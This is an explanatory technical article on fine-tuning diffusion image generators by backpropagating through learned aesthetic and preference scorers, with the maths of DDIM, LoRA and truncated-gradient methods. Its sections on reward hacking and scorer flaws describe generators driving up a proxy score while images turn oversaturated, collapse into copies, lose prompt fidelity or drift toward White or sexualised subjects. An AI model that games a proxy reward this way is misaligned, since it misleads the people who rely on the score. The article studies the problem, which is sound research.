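# Which image features are amplified when diffusion models are fine-tuned through differentiable aesthetic scorers

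## How an image generator is trained against a learned scorer

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. It is first trained to fit a large, mixed collection of images from the web, which does not guarantee attractive pictures. Since 2023, researchers have therefore added a further round of training, called fine-tuning, in which they adjust the model's weights to raise the rating that a second network gives its pictures.

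The second network is the scorer, which many papers call a reward model. It takes an image, sometimes with its prompt, and returns one number meant to predict what people would think of the image. For example, Xu, Liu and colleagues trained the scorer in *ImageReward* (2023) on 136,892 pairs of generated images that human annotators had ranked. Once trained, a scorer can rate every image the generator produces during training, which would be too many for a panel of people to rate.

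The scorer is a neural network, so a computer can calculate how the score would change if any pixel changed slightly. Direct reward backpropagation carries this information back through the process that generated the image and uses it to adjust the generator's weights. Scores rise quickly, but the images also drift towards strong colour, altered fine detail and one recurring style, and they match the prompt less closely.

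### From noise to picture

In the original training, the network receives clean images mixed with random noise. Write $x_0$ for the clean image and $\epsilon$ for the noise. The mixture is

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2},$$

where the step number $t$ sets the proportions: at $t = 0$ the image is clean, at the last step $T$ almost nothing but noise remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for its weights, has to predict the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

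Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$, and at each step the network predicts the noise that is still present, given the prompt $c$. A widely used sampling rule, DDIM, then does two things:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t).$$

The left-hand formula removes all the predicted noise at once to give a guess at the finished image. The right-hand formula adds back slightly less noise than was removed, and the next step starts from there. Early guesses are blurry. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) notes that $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of all the clean images that could lie under the noise, and these can be very different when there is a lot of noise. DDIM adds no new randomness along the way, so for fixed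 weights the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the image.

Most of the generators in this literature are latent diffusion models, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Noising and denoising operate on the latent rather than on pixels, so in these models the $x_t$ of the formulas are latents. The decoder runs once, after denoising ends. The scorer rates the decoded image, so its gradient has to pass back through the decoder before it reaches the denoising network.

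Generation also involves guidance, a trick that ties the picture more closely to the prompt. The sampler runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and combines the two predictions:

$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t).$$

The weight $w$ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. At $w = 0$, only the ordinary prediction remains. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes DRaFT, a standard form of direct reward backpropagation. Clark, Vicol and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent diffusion model, and set $w$ to 7.5 for both fine-tuning and testing, with 50 denoising steps. The scorer therefore rated images that were already guided, and fine-tuning adds its changes on top of that exaggeration.

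One more piece of machinery matters later. Changing every weight of a large generator takes a great deal of memory, so researchers usually freeze the original weights and train a small addition, a LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). Where a layer of the original network computes $W_0 x$, the adapted layer computes

$$W_0 x + BAx,$$

and only the narrow matrices $A$ and $B$ change. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ holds a million numbers, while an adapter of inner dimension 8 holds 16,000. Clark and colleagues used inner dimensions of 8 and 32, and they put adapters into the denoising network only, because adapting the text encoder or the decoder had not helped in early trials. Whatever new colours or textures appear in their images thus come from different latents. The decoder that paints the latents is the same as before.

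Multiplying the adapter's $BA$ by a number between 0 and 1 moves the generator part of the way back to its original state. Clark and colleagues found that the pictures change smoothly as this number changes.

### The objective, and two ways to climb it

The aim of the fine-tuning fits in one line. Let $\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T)$ be the finished picture that the generator makes from prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$, and let $r$ be the scorer. Training looks for weights that make

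$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

as large as possible: the expected score, averaged over prompts and over starting noise.

The formula has no term that rewards variety. For any one prompt, a generator that produces the same top-scoring picture from every sample of noise does at least as well as one that produces a hundred different good pictures. When Clark and colleagues trained models on 45 animal names with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10 without reference to the prompt, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near copies of one another. The formula also has no term that keeps the generator close to its original state. Some methods add one, and others rely on stopping training early enough.

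If the scorer is differentiable, gradient ascent on $J$ is straightforward. Write $x$ for the finished picture. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x\, r .$$

The factor $\nabla_x r$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, giving the rate at which the score changes as that value increases. The other factor converts pixel changes into weight changes through the decoder and the denoising steps. Many implementations backpropagate through only the last few of those steps, which saves memory and also trained better in Clark and colleagues' experiments. No human judges the images during this loop. The weights change in whatever direction raises the score, so even a feature that raises it very slightly still grows as long as nothing counteracts it.

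Suppose instead that the scorer is a black box that returns a number and nothing else, as a human rater would, or a program whose internals are out of reach. There is then no $\nabla_x r$ to follow. In 2023 this looked like a serious obstacle for a second reason as well. The reinforcement learning methods that had worked for language models need the probability of a whole output, and Xu and colleagues pointed out that latent diffusion models do not supply one for a whole picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) got around this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. If the sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, each step is a random draw from a known distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, and the probability of a single draw is easy to compute. The gradient of the objective then takes a form that *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity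 in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) sets out as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

Policy-gradient training uses $r$ only as a number. The trainer generates a batch of pictures, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. Current versions mostly use PPO or GRPO, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) covers both algorithms. PPO keeps training stable by limiting the size of each update.

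Policy-gradient training uses a single score for each picture and finds which changes raise it by trial and error, whereas direct reward backpropagation calculates how to change every pixel to raise the score. Clark and colleagues reported that, on the aesthetic predictor, their backpropagation method reached high scores more than 200 times faster than the 2023 policy-gradient method, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4.

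The scorer's gradient speeds up training, but it also gives access to small, coordinated pixel changes that random sampling would rarely find, and some of those may raise the score without improving the picture. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trace this suspicion to earlier work on policy-gradient training, where it was a hypothesis used to argue for training without the scorer's gradient.

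### Reward hacking

The scorer $r$ is a proxy for an unknown ideal function $r^*$, which gives the quality people would assign to an image. Reward hacking occurs when $r$ rises without a matching rise in $r^*$, or while $r^*$ falls.

That definition is broad because usage varies. Kim and Sim count any case where the score rises and perceived quality does not. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) requires that people find the images worse. *GARDO* (2025) has the strictest definition, under which hacking occurs when some generator that is optimal under the stand-in score does worse on the true reward than the generator did before fine-tuning. In symbols, $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$ for some $\pi$ that maximises $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$, where $\pi$ is the fine-tuned generator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original, $\tilde{R}$ the stand-in and $R$ the true reward.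 A model can easily be hacking by the loosest definition but not by the strictest. For example, the score may keep rising while the images improve for the first thousand training steps and lose half that gain in the next thousand, which still leaves them better than the originals.

All of these definitions refer to a quantity that is hard to observe, because human judges can look at only a few hundred pictures, and seldom at every checkpoint of a training run. The usual substitute is a held-out scorer, one not used in training. When Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2, a scorer trained on people's choices between pairs of generated images, they used two other scorers, PickScore and ImageReward, to track human preference. They note that this check is informative only if the scorers have different weaknesses.

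That condition failed when Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on HPS and tracked other measures. The aesthetic predictor's score rose along with HPS, while measures of whether the right objects were in the right places fell. Anyone who had held out only the aesthetic predictor would have judged the training a success. The fall in the other measures also illustrates how a quality that the scorer does not measure can decline while the score rises, even when no part of the system favors the decline.

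### The case of colour

Such neglect cannot fully explain why some features are amplified. Colour is the clearest example. Clark and colleagues found that training against HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. Hong and colleagues report that their HPS-trained generator produced vivid backgrounds and, often, over-saturated and unrealistic images. Their generator was Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model, and they trained it with reinforcement learning, without the scorer's gradient, so their finding is evidence about the scorer more than about backpropagation.

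Two things might explain why a scorer trained on human choices favours more saturation than people like. The raters may have preferred somewhat richer colour, and the scorer learned this correctly, but the generator's training continued past the point where they would have stopped. Or the scorer may respond to a pixel pattern that no rater cared about and that people see as strong colour.

Vision research offers some initial support for the overshoot account. In *Naturalness and image quality*, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995) had ten people rate photographs of natural scenes after changing the strength of the colours. The raters showed a small but systematic preference for pictures that were more colourful than the original and somewhat unnatural. De Ridder (1996), in *Naturalness and Image Quality*, found that rated quality rises and then falls as saturation increases. In a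 2009 experiment, *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*, Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues multiplied the chroma, or colour strength, of two scenes by factors from 0.4 to 1.8 and showed the results to twenty people. Quality ratings peaked at 1.2 and naturalness ratings at the unaltered 1.0, and both were lower at 1.8. For flat pictures, as opposed to stereoscopic ones, the gap between the quality and naturalness ratings was not statistically significant.

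The taste for extra colour is modest and not universal. In *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, Lin, Mottaghi and Shams (2023) halved the saturation of 400 photographs, and the average rating of the pleasant ones fell from 30.8 to 29.0 on a scale from −100 to 100. They did not test increases. In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020) tested increases on 16 paintings and found no major effect on liking. Laypeople reacted more favourably to the stronger colours in other respects, but art experts reported more confusion.

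So a scorer could have learned a real, weak preference for richer colour, but this doesn't show that any scorer did. These viewers judged photographs and paintings, while the scorers learned mostly from generated pictures. The downturn in human ratings also restrains a generator only if the scorer's output falls at a similar point. If the training data contain few garish pictures, the scorer's output may keep rising where human ratings fall.

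The remedy depends on whether the scorer has learned a preference that raters really have. If it has, its gradient points in the right direction, and the trainer needs to use it better, for example by stopping earlier or reducing the adapter's strength. If the scorer responds to something raters never cared about, these changes only make the error smaller, and the scorer itself needs to be fixed.

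## What the scorers measure and what they miss

What a scorer learns depends on the human judgements in its training data and on what its network can detect in a picture. The LAION aesthetic predictor, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward recur in the fine-tuning experiments. All four start from a network that already relates pictures to words. For the first three, that network is CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on images and captions from the internet. One encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings indicates how well the picture and text match.

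CLIP alone predicts people's preferences poorly. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) tested it on pairs of images for the same prompt, and it gave the preferred image the higher score 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each scorer therefore adds training on human judgements, which differ considerably between scorers.

### Ratings of single images

The aesthetic predictor comes from LAION, the organisation behind the web-image collection LAION-5B. It uses only the picture:

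$$s(x) = g\big(E_{\text{img}}(x)\big),$$

where $E_{\text{img}}$ is CLIP's image encoder and $g$ is a small function that converts the embedding into a rating. Accounts of $g$ differ. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score*, call it a linear estimator, while Hong and colleagues describe a feed-forward network. In either case, a good photograph of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a bridge. Agreement with the prompt is a neglected property of this scorer by design.

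According to Wu and colleagues, the scorer's training data include AVA, a collection of people's ratings of photographs, and Simulacra, a similar collection for generated images. Raters scored each image individually rather than comparing two versions of the same scene. A scorer trained on such data can learn to reward subject matter as easily as execution. If raters scored sunsets higher than car parks, a mediocre picture of a sunset would have an advantage over a well-made picture of a car park.

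The predictor also helped to select the data on which Stable Diffusion was first trained, before anyone fine-tuned the model against the predictor's gradient.

Some recent work uses a newer network, Aesthetic Predictor 2.5. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to check generators they had trained against HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2. Despite the similar names, a finding about the LAION predictor may not hold for Aesthetic Predictor 2.5, and the 2023 figures for HPSv2 may not hold for HPSv2.1.

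### Choices between images

For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors without special training in art to rank several images for the same prompt. The contractors were told to rank an attractive, clear image above a blurred or distorted one, even if the worse-looking image fitted the prompt better. They were to consider fit to the prompt only when two images were about equally appealing. Giving up some accuracy for looks is therefore consistent with the raters' instructions.

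The training set holds 645,090 choices, from 107,515 prompts with four images each, and one person ranked each group. The images came from CogView2, DALL·E 2, two versions of Stable Diffusion, and a set of real photographs. Many prompts came from DiffusionDB, a database of prompts that users had typed into an image generator. Of these, 28.5% contained the word "artstation", the name of an art website, and about 15% named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts to remove most such words. As a result, raters who ranked a glossy illustration above a plain one were often expressing their own taste, because the prompt they saw no longer asked for that style.

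HPSv2 is a version of CLIP whose weights these choices have adjusted. For a prompt $p$ and an image $x$, its score is

$$s(p, x) = 100\; E_{\text{txt}}(p)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x),$$

with both embeddings scaled to length one, so that the product is the cosine. The theoretical maximum is 100, but real scores occupy a narrow band. On prompts for animation-style pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 27.26 and the best of the 2023 models 28.24.

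Training works on pairs. The model's predicted probability that people prefer image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ is

$$\hat{y}_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two cosines multiplied by a learned constant. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Increasing that difference in favour of the image the raters preferred always improves the fit to that pair. The formula sets no limit on how colourful an image should be, so a scorer can learn one only from pairs in which the raters preferred the less colourful image.

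The network's input resolution also limits what it can detect. HPSv2 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and reduces each one to 1,024 numbers. A 512 by 512 image from Stable Diffusion must shrink to about a fifth of its pixels before scoring, and it loses much of its finest texture. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how resolution affects people's preferences.

PickScore has nearly the same formula, but its raters were people who wanted the images they were judging. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where a user typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, repeating this until the user changed the prompt. The training set contains 583,747 judgements from 4,375 users. For ties, training pushes both predicted preference probabilities towards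 one half.

These images varied in the strength of guidance, which exaggerates a prompt's effect on the picture. For one version of Stable Diffusion XL, users usually preferred images made at a guidance scale of 9 to those made at 3. PickScore could therefore have learned to reward the look of strongly guided images. That look would be a predictive feature, meaning that it correlates with people's choices in the data. A generator trained against PickScore could push it further than in any image the users saw.

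Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, another network trained on images and text. BLIP combines the features of the image and the prompt through cross-attention, which lets each part of one draw on parts of the other, and a small network turns the result into a score. Unlike a cosine, this score has no fixed range, and the average scores for six generators ran from −1.24 to 0.26. The training objective is the same formula for pairs given above.

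ImageReward's annotators saw four to nine images per prompt, all from DiffusionDB. They rated each image for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the group. The model soon began to overfit, memorising its 8,878 training prompts at the expense of new ones. Xu and colleagues froze 70% of BLIP's layers to counter this, which left much of its original image processing unchanged.

### How far raters agree

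Some of a scorer's errors are unavoidable because people disagree about which image is better. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators chose the same image in 65.3% of pairs on average. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement for HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2.

Shen and colleagues cite other human agreement rates from earlier reports, 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPDv2. The first is close to Xu and colleagues' number, but Wu and colleagues report 65.7% as HPSv2's accuracy on that set and 65.3% as human agreement. The HPDv2 figure is lower than any of the agreement rates Wu and colleagues report for individual pairs of image sources, the lowest of which is 61.6%. It may come from a different calculation, but these results don't support treating it as the dataset's established rate.

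Agreement depends heavily on which images people compare. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing them with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fine-tuning mostly involves the harder kind of comparison, which is whether a picture is slightly better than what the same generator made before.

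The following table gives the percentage of pairs for which each scorer, or one person, picked the image that the reference raters preferred.

| | ImageReward test set | HPDv2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 76.8 | 56.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | not tested |
| One person | 65.3 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
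| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 |

Guessing scores above 50% on Pick-a-Pic because Kirstain et al. gave half a point when either the prediction or the user's answer, but not both, was a tie. Their human judges were friends and colleagues who did not know what the users had in mind, so PickScore's lead over them is weak evidence that it judges pictures better than people do.

The aesthetic predictor performs the least consistently. It does well on HPDv2, which includes images from both strong and weak generators, but no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic. It seems able to distinguish a good generator from a bad one but barely able to predict which of two comparable pictures a person will like. Training a generator against it depends mostly on the second ability.

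High accuracy makes a scorer useful for selecting images. When Kirstain and colleagues generated many images per prompt and took the one each scorer rated highest, people preferred PickScore's top image to the aesthetic predictor's in 85.1% of comparisons. But all the candidates came from an unmodified generator, so the result does not extend to images from a generator trained to produce higher-scoring images.

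### Richer images and lower scores

Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP undervalue detailed pictures. They had a language model expand short prompts into more elaborate ones and generated images from both versions. They claim that, for the same short prompt, the plain image tends to score higher than the richer one, although people would prefer the richer one. They call this the scoring paradox.

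Their explanation divides the information in an image $v$ into a part it shares with the text $t$ and a part the text leaves open:

$$I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v\,|\,t).$$

They then model CLIP's score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}.$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image captures all of them. If the image contains 5 more units, its total is 9 and the score is $4/\sqrt{4\cdot 9} = 0.67$. If it contains 12 more, its total is 16 and the score drops to 0.5, although the image still shows everything the prompt asked for.

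The formula is a model of CLIP's behaviour, since the network itself computes an angle between embeddings, not a quantity of information. Another, simpler explanation is that an elaborate image contains things the short prompt does not mention, and a scorer that measures fit to the prompt will give it a lower score because of them.

The size of the effect varies greatly between scorers. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo as the generator, the average ImageReward score fell from 0.955 for plain images to 0.914 for richer ones. HPSv2 fell from 0.277 to 0.276, and PickScore from 22.034 to 22.012. The HPSv2 drop is 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, on which about one point separated Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the best model of 2023. The aesthetic predictor's average score rose from 6.555 to 6.780.

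Another test by Ba and colleagues weakens the claim further. They paired images that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred with new, richer images made from expanded prompts. HPSv2 scored the richer image higher in 71.6% of pairs, PickScore in 75.4%, ImageReward in 58.0%, and plain CLIP in 52.8%. The richer images came from more advanced generators, which may have raised their scores for reasons other than richness. They also count as better because of how Ba and colleagues made them, not because raters chose them over the others.

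The paradox therefore describes plain CLIP fairly well and appears weakly in ImageReward. Training on human choices seems to have removed most of it from HPSv2 and PickScore, so it is not enough to explain a loss of detail under those two scorers.

### The people in the picture

Some of what a scorer registers has nothing to do with quality. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of matched images that differ mainly in the apparent race and gender of the person shown. They then fitted a regression,

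$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}) + \epsilon,$$

in which all the coefficients after $\beta_0$ should be close to zero if the score reflects only the quality of the picture.

Among images that were otherwise closely matched, HPS and ImageReward ranked those of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest. The order stayed the same when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest", so a general association of White faces with good qualities cannot explain it. For prompts that named an occupation, the gap in scores between images of women and men followed the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. The images also differed slightly in jewellery, facial hair or background, but the pattern recurred across three separate image sets.

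In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues kept the generator's weights fixed and used the scorers' gradients to adjust only the starting noise, under prompts that did not mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". They started from noise that produced a person of a known racial group, then classified the person again after optimisation by comparing the image's CLIP embedding with those of portraits of people who had stated their own race. Of the images that began with a Black subject, 86.1% ended with one classified as White under HPS, 80.5% under ImageReward, 8.0% under PickScore and 5.7% under the aesthetic predictor. A control that used a simple measure of high-frequency detail, which involves no training data, gave 10.4%. The drift therefore comes from particular scorers rather than from following a gradient in general.

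Optimising against PickScore instead raised the rate at which a classifier flagged images as sexual, by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some sexual images and prompts remained in their dataset after filtering, so PickScore may have learned this from its users' choices. If so, sexual content is a predictive feature in the strict sense, even though other people may not want it in their pictures. The origin of the racial ranking is less clear. It could come from the raters' choices, the images they saw, or what CLIP and BLIP had learned before any rater was involved.

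### Malformed objects

Generated images often contain impossible shapes, such as an extra limb, a bent tennis racket or two objects fused into one. Hong and colleagues tested whether scorers penalise such shapes. They assembled 202 pairs of images, with both images in a pair generated from the same prompt and people having judged one clean and the other flawed. A scorer got one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

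Accuracy was 0.42 for the aesthetic predictor, 0.53 for HPS and 0.68 for ImageReward. PickScore was not tested. In an example from Hong and colleagues, with the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the flawed image higher (0.2896) than the clean one (0.2272).

A scorer that does not measure artefacts at all would be expected to have an accuracy near 0.5. It would choose between the images in each pair based on other differences, such as colour or composition, and unless those correlate with the flaws, they favour the clean image about half the time. With 202 pairs, pure guessing would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 95% of the time, and HPS falls well inside that range. During fine-tuning, a scorer that does not measure artefacts provides no steady pressure against malformed objects.

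The aesthetic predictor's 0.42 is slightly lower than guessing would explain. Reversing its rankings would give 0.58, so its scores carry some information about artefacts, but with the wrong sign. It may respond to something that accompanied the flaws in these images, such as a busier scene or stronger colour. This test cannot show what that is, because the images in each pair differ in more than the flaw.

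The HPS result is surprising because Wu and colleagues had told their raters to place distorted images below clear ones, so the training data should have included the relevant judgements. ImageReward's annotators also rated fidelity, and that scorer did better. Evidently, a scorer can fail to detect a fault even when its raters were asked about it. The shrunken input image may be one reason. CLIP's original training may be another, since a caption can fit a picture without mentioning that a hand has six fingers.

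Networks built to judge technical image quality did no better, with MANIQA reaching 0.39 and DeQA 0.51. A general vision-language model reached 0.80 when asked directly whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, after Hong and colleagues had refined the wording of the question on a small set of labelled images. A network can therefore detect many of these flaws, even though the most widely used scorers mostly miss them.

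### Changing one property at a time

Neither these pairs nor Ba and colleagues' richer images isolate saturation, contrast, blur or sharpness. An expanded prompt changes the objects, lighting and composition as well as the amount of detail. Stronger guidance, which Pick-a-Pic users liked, also changes many features at once.

A cleaner test would change one property of a finished image in small steps and score each version. Kuijsters and colleagues did this for colour strength with human raters, whose ratings peaked at about 1.2 times the original strength. If HPSv2's scores for the same images also peaked there, the scorer would have learned both that people prefer richer colour and where that preference ends. If the scores were still rising at the strongest setting, it would have learned only the preference for richer colour.

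## How the scorer's gradient changes the generator

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the score rather than its value, so two scorers that rank almost every pair of test images the same way can still change a generator in different directions. The gradient reaches the weights through the decoder and the denoising network, which amplify some changes and shrink others, so the features that grow most may not be the ones that affect the score most.

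### From the score to the weights

The decoder $D$ turns the finished latent $x_0$ into the picture $x = D(x_0)$. The backward pass starts with the gradient of the score with respect to the picture, $\nabla_x r$, which contains 786,432 numbers for a 512 × 512 RGB picture. The scorer usually rates a shrunken copy, so a fine pattern that averages out when the picture is shrunk barely affects the score, and the gradient along it is close to zero.

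The decoder's derivatives convert the picture's gradient into a gradient for the latent:

$$\delta_0 = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_0}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x r .$$

Each entry of $\delta_0$ is the rate at which the score rises as one number in the latent increases. For the denoising steps, it helps to collect the terms of the DDIM rule:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t),\qquad a_t=\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t},\quad b_t=\sigma_{t-1}-a_t\sigma_t .$$

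The latent $x_t$ affects the next latent directly, through multiplication by $a_t$, and also indirectly, because the network's noise prediction depends on it. The backward signal follows both routes:

$$\delta_t=\left(a_t I+b_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\delta_{t-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The same network runs at every step, so its weights receive a contribution from each one:

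$$\nabla_\theta r=\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\delta_{t-1}.$$

Steps count down, so $t=1$ is the last denoising step, and its contribution uses $\delta_0$ unchanged. In a 50-step run, the first denoising step's contribution uses a signal that has passed through 49 of the brackets above. The signal would grow about 7,600-fold if each bracket stretched it by 20%, and almost vanish if each shrank it by 20%.

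The other difficulty is memory, which researchers solved early. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* that recording a full chain of Stable Diffusion steps would take about a terabyte. Training only LoRA adapters halved that. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, reduced it to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor.

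### Where each method cuts the gradient

All direct reward backpropagation algorithms use this sum. They differ in which terms they keep and in what they do to $\delta$ during the backward pass.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside ImageReward, backpropagates through only one network call. It runs most of a 40-step generation without recording anything for the backward pass, then stops at a random point in the last ten steps and makes that call. The one-step formula for $\hat{x}_0$ then gives an estimate of the finished image, which the scorer rates. Xu and colleagues chose the stopping range by scoring these estimates throughout generation. All of them scored low up to step 15, some good ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad. ReFL also mixes in the original training objective on captioned images,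 which slows overfitting to the scorer.

Basic DRaFT records all 50 steps and computes the whole sum. The variant DRaFT-$K$ keeps only the last $K$ terms, where $K$ is the truncation depth. It uses a stop-gradient operation, which leaves the forward computation unchanged but makes the backward pass treat $x_K$ as a constant. At $K=1$, only the final step's term remains.

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") computes extra gradients from that final step. It adds the last step's small amount of noise back to the finished latent, removes it with a recorded network call, and scores the result. Clark and colleagues did this twice per image with fresh noise and summed the gradients. This required about 10% more computation, but training took roughly half as many steps as with DRaFT-1.

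While developing AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that backpropagating through every denoising step made the generator collapse within two epochs and produce the same image for every prompt. They therefore drew a new truncation depth at random, from 0 to 50, for each update. Late steps still receive gradient more often than early ones, but every step gets trained.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reached the early steps by a different route. Their method, DRTune, applies the stop-gradient to the network's input, which removes the network from the path back, so that

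$$\delta_t = a_t\,\delta_{t-1}.$$

Under the DDIM rule, these multipliers combine to give $\delta_t=\delta_0/\alpha_t$, so every step receives the same gradient pattern at a different strength, and the gradient does not explode. DRTune trains five equally spaced steps per update and, like ReFL, stops sampling early and predicts the final image in one step. Its gradient is less accurate than the true gradient because it ignores how a change to an early latent alters every later prediction.

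In *You Only Look One Step*, Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) derive nearly the same shortcut from the mathematics of parallel sampling. Their method, SDO, trains a single random step per update. They prove that its error is at most proportional to $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is below 1 and measures how quickly a parallel version of the sampler converges. They argue that $\lambda$ is small in practice because such samplers converge within a few rounds.

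Direct-Align, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, does not follow the sampling chain at all. It starts from a clean image $x_0$, adds a known sample of noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, and then removes the noise in one step. Most of the removal uses the known noise, and the network's prediction supplies only a small part, $\Delta\sigma$:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\sigma_t-\Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}.$$

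Substituting the expression for $x_t$ shows why this works:

$$\hat{x}_0=x_0+\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\alpha_t}\big(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big).$$

The recovered image is the original plus the network's error, scaled by a small factor proportional to $\Delta\sigma$. An ordinary one-step guess uses $\sigma_t$ instead of $\Delta\sigma$, so at high noise the error ruins the picture. On FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator than Stable Diffusion, Shen and colleagues recovered coarse structure even from the earliest 5% of the process. At 25%, the recovered image was nearly indistinguishable from the original. The scorer therefore receives a plausible picture even when the gradient goes to an early step. Direct-Align repeats this at several noise levels and gives the late ones less weight.

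| Method | Steps that receive gradient in one update | Image that the scorer rates |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one, at random, near the end | one-step guess |
| DRaFT | all | finished image |
| DRaFT-$K$ | the last $K$ | finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | the last one, repeated with fresh noise | finished image and re-denoised copies |
| AlignProp | the last $K$, with $K$ random | finished image |
| DRTune | five, equally spaced, network input cut | one-step guess from near the end |
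| SDO | one, at random, from any point | finished image |
| Direct-Align | one call at each of several noise levels | clean image, noised and recovered |

### How deep the gradient should go

Clark and colleagues compared truncation depths on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained each version against HPSv2 for 10,000 steps, then averaged its HPSv2 score over four groups of test prompts.

| Version | HPSv2 score |
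|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2695 |
| $K=50$ (the full chain) | 0.3033 |
| $K=30$ | 0.3116 |
| $K=10$ | 0.3431 |
| $K=5$ | 0.3500 |
| $K=1$ | 0.3467 |
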